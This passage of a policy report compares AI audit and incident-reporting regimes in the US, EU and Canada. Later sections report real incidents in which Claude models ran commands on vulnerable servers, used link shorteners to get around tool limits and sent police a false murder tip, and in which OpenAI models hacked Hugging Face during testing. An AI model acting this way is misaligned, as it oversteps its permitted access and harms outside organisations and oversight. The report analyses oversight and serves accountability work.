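Other laws may build on these. Virginia's legislature has asked a commission to recommend a licensing system for auditors. An analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that California's laws were a first step and that she expected 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

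### Federal promises and government tests

The federal government has relied on agreements with companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the end of September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX met officials to discuss it in December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

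In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, describes the accord as involving internal risk reviews followed by checks from outside auditors and evaluators, whose reports each company's board would consider independently. This could help if directors learn of problems that managers would rather keep quiet. But directors also answer to shareholders who want the company to release its products, and the public can't check an audit report that only the board sees.

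The companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire their auditors. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026), so the companies may choose their auditors before agreeing what good controls look like. The accord is also nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), so a company that missed the deadline would risk embarrassment more than a penalty.

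Government testing of models before release has gone further in practice. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the Commerce Department in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the companies share early versions of their models and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads evaluations of their capabilities and security. The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, had made similar agreements under the Biden administration.

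These testers have early access to the model, and they don't need the developer's fees. A government can also bring classified knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks that no private auditor could lawfully use. The weakness is that the public cannot see what standard the government applies. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary process for reviewing new frontier models, but by September the administration had not published the framework behind it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates asked him to release it and objected to a confidential process for giving the government priority access to models. (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation.)

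The government has good reason to keep some test questions secret, but less reason to hide who decides which models to test, how long testing takes and what happens after a worrying result. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell a careful review from a lenient one, or from one used to punish a company for unrelated reasons.

### Levels of assurance

Audits with the same name can justify very different amounts of confidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe the difference. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system, while at the higher levels they rely less on its word and examine the whole company.

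| Level | What it offers | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited assurance, with heavier reliance on the company's information | The best of current practice; recommended for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, a wider view of the company | Recommended soon for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and wider coverage than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
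| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

If AAL-4 is out of reach, nobody can currently guarantee that an audit would catch a developer determined to deceive its auditors. Audits today can still find mistakes, missing records and commitments that staff forgot to keep, which may well be more common than deliberate fraud.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as well as its models, because a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company uses it. For example, thieves could steal its weights, or staff could give it too much freedom on internal systems. The Illinois audit resembles AAL-2 in this respect, since the auditor examines internal controls and unredacted documents. It is narrower in that it mainly checks compliance, while Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare a company's practices with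 the best in the industry.

Brundage and colleagues borrow many of their ideas from other industries. Companies already show their secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security firms they pay to break into their systems, all under strict confidentiality terms. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit body, inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can discipline them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

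Some of the paper's dozens of co-authors work for organisations that evaluate models or sell testing, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. These organisations might gain from a larger market for audits. That is a reason to scrutinise the paper's claims about demand, but its warnings about current audits are no less credible, because they reflect badly on the co-authors' own field.

### Objections to outside audits

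Perhaps the most practical worry is that too few people can do the work. Latham & Watkins point out that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence. Independence rules make the shortage worse. A firm that helped a developer design its safety tests knows those tests well, but it could not audit them under California's registry.

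Only a few companies count as large frontier developers, however, so Illinois needs a handful of competent teams rather than a profession. Accountants and safety researchers can also work together, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. Two years might be enough to build these teams. The three months between the White House accord and its deadline for hiring auditors look much too short, unless the companies hire firms they already know.

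Auditors also depend on their clients for money. Illinois forbids a fee that varies with the result, but a client can still decline to renew the contract. Suppose an auditor charges $3 million a year and expects to keep a client for ten years. A harsh first report would not affect that year's fee, but it could cost the firm the other $27 million.

Defenders of private auditing reply that auditors need a good reputation to attract clients. The Transparency Coalition cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved the books of the energy company Enron and collapsed after Enron's fraud came to light. But the case supports the critics at least as well, because Andersen had one of the best reputations in its industry and approved the books anyway. Investors learned the truth only when Enron was failing, and a bad audit of a dangerous AI model could be discovered only when the model causes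 a disaster.

A better answer is to change who picks the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. A state could charge developers a fee and assign the auditors itself. Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running its law, so it would already have a way to collect the fee. Canada could make the same change for peer review, where departments now choose their own reviewers.

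Secrecy is a harder problem because some of it is justified. A full report on a model's biology tests might help someone build a weapon, and a detailed account of how a company protects its weights might help a thief. A reasonable compromise is for an auditor to read the secret material and publish a conclusion. The public then has to trust the auditor, which makes independence even more important. It also helps if the published version describes what the auditor saw and did. Illinois requires the report to cover the auditor's methods and the kind of information it reviewed, although the developer can redact parts before publication.

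An audit could also make people feel safer than they should. Customers who hear that a model has "passed an independent audit" may assume that someone tested it and found it safe, when the auditor may only have confirmed that the company followed its own rules. The law firm Cooley warns developers that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. A company that heeds this warning may involve its lawyers early and prefer an auditor who puts as little as possible in writing.

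Narrow audits still seem better than none. Without them, the public has only the developer's word that it kept its promises. The cases of late reports and disabled filters show that developers sometimes break their promises, sometimes without knowing it. The danger of false reassurance is mainly a reason to label audits accurately. An auditor who checked only compliance should state on the first page that the report does not show the model to be safe.

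### Which checks a developer can avoid

The frontier regimes look much stronger if one counts every announced check than if one counts only those that a developer cannot refuse.

| Check | When it applies | Can a developer avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators under the EU Code | Since August 2025 | Yes, by not signing the Code or by qualifying for an exception |
| Tests by the AI Office | Enforceable since August 2026 | No, if the office has grounds to test |
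| US government tests before release | Latest agreements signed in May 2026 | Formally, yes |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Due by 31 December 2026 | Yes |
| Annual audit in Illinois | From January 2028 | No, if it is a large frontier developer |
| California's verification organisations | Criteria due by January 2028 | Yes |

Direct testing is the clearest advance on the questionnaires. Outside evaluators have attacked frontier models' safeguards and measured the models' abilities, while a Canadian peer reviewer may never run the system. The AI Office can also have a model withdrawn, a power well beyond any that a peer reviewer has. If the office uses its powers, frontier developers will face a tougher check than Canadian departments do, except at Level IV, where ministers must approve the system.

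Most of the audits have been promised but not yet carried out. No developer has to undergo one in the United States until 2028, and federal law could change the Illinois requirement before then. Under the bill's text, a developer can meet the state's requirements by following a federal standard that the state accepts as equivalent, but only if that standard requires independent audits at least about as strict. The White House accord is unlikely to qualify in its present form because it imposes no requirements.

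Canada still does better on timing. The department publishes the review before the system goes into use, while officials can still change the design. Illinois audits happen once a year. If a developer released a model in February 2028 and received its audit report in December, the public might not learn until January 2029 that the company had skipped a safety test, after people had been using the model for eleven months.

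## Keeping an assessment current

An assessment can be accurate when it is finished and wrong a year later because the system has changed or people have started using it for something else. A department can deal with this by answering the same questions again. The questions can also become outdated while the system stays the same, because officials or researchers learn of a danger that nobody had thought to ask about. Someone then has to write better questions and apply them to systems that have already passed.

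### When Canada requires a new assessment

Canada requires departments to complete the assessment at design and again before production, which is too early to show how the system performs in regular service. Under the Government of Canada's current guidance, departments must then review, approve and update the published assessment on a schedule, and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes.

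The guidance sets no interval for reviews, but it suggests more frequent ones for systems that handle many cases, affect many clients, operate in fast-changing conditions or reach Level III or IV. An earlier edition from the Government of Canada mentioned only updates after a change. A schedule is useful because conditions can change even when the system does not. A model trained on benefit claims from a period of low unemployment may do badly when a recession brings in different claimants.

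A significant modification, such as an upgrade or a new group of clients, requires a new assessment and perhaps updated privacy, security and legal reviews. Under the Government of Canada's scope guide, a department does not need a new assessment for ordinary maintenance, security patches, a move to another host or retraining that does not significantly affect how the system works.

It is hard to tell whether retraining a model changes it enough to require a new assessment. If Employment and Social Development Canada used newer claims to retrain its model for sorting old benefit claims, the purpose and the clients would stay the same, but the model might make different mistakes. The department would have to test the new version to learn whether the change was significant, so it would do much of the work of a reassessment before knowing whether it needed one.

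### From 57 questions to 106

Canada's algorithmic impact assessment questionnaire has nearly doubled in length. The first online version, preserved as the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, had "around 57 questions" and took 35 minutes. The questionnaire had 85 questions in 2024 and now has 106. The early growth is hard to measure exactly because the first figure is approximate and the old form had many follow-up questions.

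Most of the increase since 2024 concerns the technology. Questions about the system and its algorithm rose from 3 to 18, and the points they can add rose from 6 to 32. They now cover, for example, accountability for the system and the algorithm's use of protected characteristics. Data questions increased from 10 to 16 and consultation questions from 2 to 4, while project questions fell from 16 to 10.

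The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) explains many of the additions. Officials proposed asking whether a system creates barriers for people with disabilities, whether the department has tested it on people of different backgrounds, and whether it relies on proxies, such as postal codes, which can stand in for race. They also wanted departments to name the developer and describe the model. If the answers identify the underlying model, the central office could find every assessed system that shares a fault, which it can't do from the federal AI register.

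The Secretariat must review the Directive every two years and began its fourth review in 2024. The third review, in 2022–23, added an assessment of the reasons for automating and of the effects on people with disabilities. It is therefore wrong to call the questionnaire static.

The guidance tells departments to update an assessment when the system changes, but not when the questionnaire does. If a department assessed a system in 2021 and has not changed the system since, it might not answer the newer questions about proxies until its next scheduled review, and the department decides when that review happens.

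### When a supplier changes the model

A department that rents a commercial model may not control when the model changes. Suppose the benefits office has finished assessing its chat assistant, and the supplier then replaces the underlying model. The office needs a new assessment if the new model can analyse much more than the old one, but not if the change amounts to routine maintenance. The scope guide has no separate rule for suppliers' updates, so the office has to decide which applies, perhaps from only a short release note.

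An update can make a model more accurate on average and still harm some clients. Suppose 1,000 of the office's 10,000 files a year come from people who write poor English or French. The old model leaves out an important fact in 20 of those files and in 30 of the other 9,000. The new model does so in 35 of the first group and 10 of the second. Total errors fall from 50 to 45, so the supplier can truthfully advertise a more accurate model, but the risk of an omission rises by 75% for people who write poor English or French.

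The office would discover this only by testing the new model on its own files. It could keep a fixed set of old cases, with the important facts marked, and run them through each new version before switching. It would need advance notice and a period when both versions are available, which it would have to negotiate in the contract.

The Directive's rules on software are less helpful. They have required departments to obtain and keep every released version of the proprietary components in their systems, and the 2024 review proposed extending this to all components. A department can do that with software it installs on its own computers, but a company that sells access to its best model over the internet is unlikely to hand over a copy. Once the company retires the old version, the department has to accept the new one or stop using the product.

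### When a frontier developer must reassess

The EU Code is more specific about what makes an assessment out of date. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company supplements its full assessment with lighter tests throughout the model's life. It decides in advance when to run them, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute or when the model becomes available to a wider group of users. If the results are worrying, the company may have to repeat the full assessment.

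The company must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include:

- more training, new tools or extra computing power that changes what the model can do;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into products;
- a serious incident or near miss, involving either this model or a similar one;
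- new evidence that the original tests were a poor guide, or much better methods of testing.

The last example concerns outdated assessment questions. A developer may have to reassess an unchanged model because researchers have found a better way to examine it. Canada's guidance does not list better methods as a reason to reassess a system.

If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this update if the model's capabilities and tendencies have not changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. The first exception could be a problem if people start using an unchanged model differently. The general duty to update would still apply,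 but the company would have to notice the change in use and judge it material.

Under the Code, companies must review their frameworks at least every 12 months, including any failures to follow them. The Code also requires "state-of-the-art" testing, so companies have to replace outdated tests without waiting for new rules. The list of four specified risks, however, does not update automatically. The experts who led the drafting recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, perhaps every two years, which would match Canada's timetable.

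California ties transparency reports to model releases, although a large developer must also review its framework at least once a year. If researchers found a dangerous ability in an unchanged model six months after its release, the statute would not require another report.

Even when a duty is tied to release, people can dispute whether a company has met it. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. This was the group's second such complaint of the year.

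### Models that resemble earlier ones

Developers often release a smaller or cheaper version of a model they have already tested, and repeating every test would waste time and scarce expertise. The Code therefore allows lighter treatment for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The company compares the new model with a reference model whose risks it has already found acceptable. The new model must create no materially different risk scenario, score no higher on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, and have no known difference that would materially increase the risk.

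If a model qualifies, the company does not have to use outside evaluators, produce six-monthly reports or publish a summary of its Model Report. It must still give the AI Office a justification for the comparison.

This is a sensible way to save work, but the choice of reference model matters a lot. A model already on the market when the Commission published the Code in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's process, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

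The Code also lets companies disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk. If a company compared each version only with the one before, it could disregard five one-point gains even though they add up to five points. The criteria do not expressly limit this kind of drift. The AI Office could guard against it by asking companies to compare each version with the last model that outside evaluators tested.

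If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped on the related model. It must act sooner if it has grounds to think the related model's risks are unacceptable too.

### Models in use before release

Canada's Directive does not cover research and experiments, provided the results do not affect decisions about real clients. This exemption makes sense for a model that sorts claims, because testing it on old files does not affect the claimants. But a frontier model may be able to run programs and use websites during a test, and the developer's staff may work with it for months before any customer does.

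The EU Code's rules on using a model also cover the company's own use. A company should continue developing or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Its Model Report must describe how it has used the model, including to build, supervise or test other models. But the report is due only when the model goes on the market, so the AI Office could learn about risky internal use months afterwards. If the company kept the model for itself, it might never have to file a Model Report.

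The state laws go further here, because California requires regular summaries of internal risk whether or not a model is released. Illinois will also require such summaries, sent to the state's emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate's Republican caucus. These summaries cover only catastrophic risk, so a developer could leave out a model that disrupts a few websites during internal testing.

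### Reporting incidents

Developers also have to tell officials when something goes wrong. The deadlines vary by jurisdiction and, in the EU, by the kind of harm.

| Rules | Incident | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | As above |
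| EU Code | Death | 10 days | As above |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | As above |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

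California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the EU Code, a company updates its first report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The EU deadlines start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and California's when the developer discovers the incident. Such a rule is probably unavoidable, since companies cannot report incidents they do not know about, but it means a company with poor monitoring may have fewer reports to file. The EU Code tries to prevent this by requiring companies to monitor models after release and to collect relevant records before an incident occurs, because the evidence may otherwise be lost.

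Under Canada's 2024 proposal, departments would use their records of complaints and staff overrides to correct faults, but the clause sets no deadline and doesn't name anyone outside the department to inform. A department might therefore find that a model had been refusing valid claims and fix the model without telling anyone except the claimants.

### A false murder tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes Claude models acting improperly on real websites. The models ran commands on a server with a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, reached data behind a fee or access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic said the effects were minimal. It notified the agencies and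 briefed the White House.

In one test, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip suggesting it had seen someone near the scene. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

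Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that no investigator had received it. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The reporting deadlines would probably not have helped, because a false tip that nobody read is much less serious than the harms they cover. Better monitoring might have helped. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour.

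Anthropic's first search missed the fourth case in which its models entered other organisations' systems, and the company took even longer to find that one. The incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. An outside review can therefore uncover an old incident before the reviewers have read anything, because the company has to gather its records for them.

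### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In a more serious incident in July, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI disclosed it the same month. On 30 July, when Anthropic announced its first three cases, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) noted that both companies' disclosures showed models reaching real systems during safety tests.

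Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state's main frontier AI law did not cover the incident. Most of the statute's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing this one, and Scott Wiener, the legislator behind both, called the veto a mistake.

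The EU Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches fits much better, since it does not require anyone to be hurt. A signatory would have five days to report a qualifying breach, even if the model was still in development.

In August, OpenAI itself asked California to tighten SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The state attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed the company (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). By mid-November he had sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). A state can evidently pursue a company over an incident that its AI safety law did not require the company to report,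 but a lawsuit four months later does not provide an early warning.

OpenAI has since promised to disclose more voluntarily. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. According to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026), the company was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues. Voluntary reports can help other developers learn from near misses that fall below every legal threshold, but the company decides which reports to publish and when.

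The cases at both companies also show a gap in assessments timed to release. The models acted during tests or internal work, the stage that Canada's Directive mostly exempts. If a developer waits until launch to assess what its model might do to outsiders, it may already have been running the model on the open internet for months.

### What developers publish about use

Incident reports cover the worst events. To keep the rest of an assessment current, a developer also needs to know how people ordinarily use its model, and outsiders need some of the same information to check the developer's assumptions.

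Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examined 13 developers, using more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. It found that the leading companies made significant progress in publishing data on use over the past year, but only moderate progress in reporting incidents and policy violations. The rest of the field made limited progress on incidents. The public now has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are.

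Developers report child sexual abuse material that people generate or upload, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. They also put more effort into collecting feedback on security than on broader harm to users. So a security researcher may have a clear way to report a flaw, while a claimant whose file the model summarised badly may not even know which company made the model.

*Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, an earlier report by Tanjaya and Pratt for the same organisation, lists usage data a developer could share, including use by country, sector and task, and information about the products others build on its model. From this data, a developer might learn that government offices had begun using its model heavily to summarise claims, and then test whether the summaries omit facts. Tanjaya and Pratt recommend common standards and national bodies to monitor models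 after release, because companies have weak incentives to publish such data and no agreed format for it.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Liang and Bommasani, 2025), a broader measure, reports that the average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index added new criteria and several new companies, so the fall does not mean that each developer became more secretive. But use and impact after release were among the subjects on which companies disclosed least, along with training data and compute.

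Published figures can also mislead without a total to compare them with. If a developer bans 2,000 accounts for fraud in one quarter and 4,000 in the next, fraud may have doubled, or the developer may have doubled its monitoring. To tell which, readers would need to know how many accounts it checked and how it chose them.
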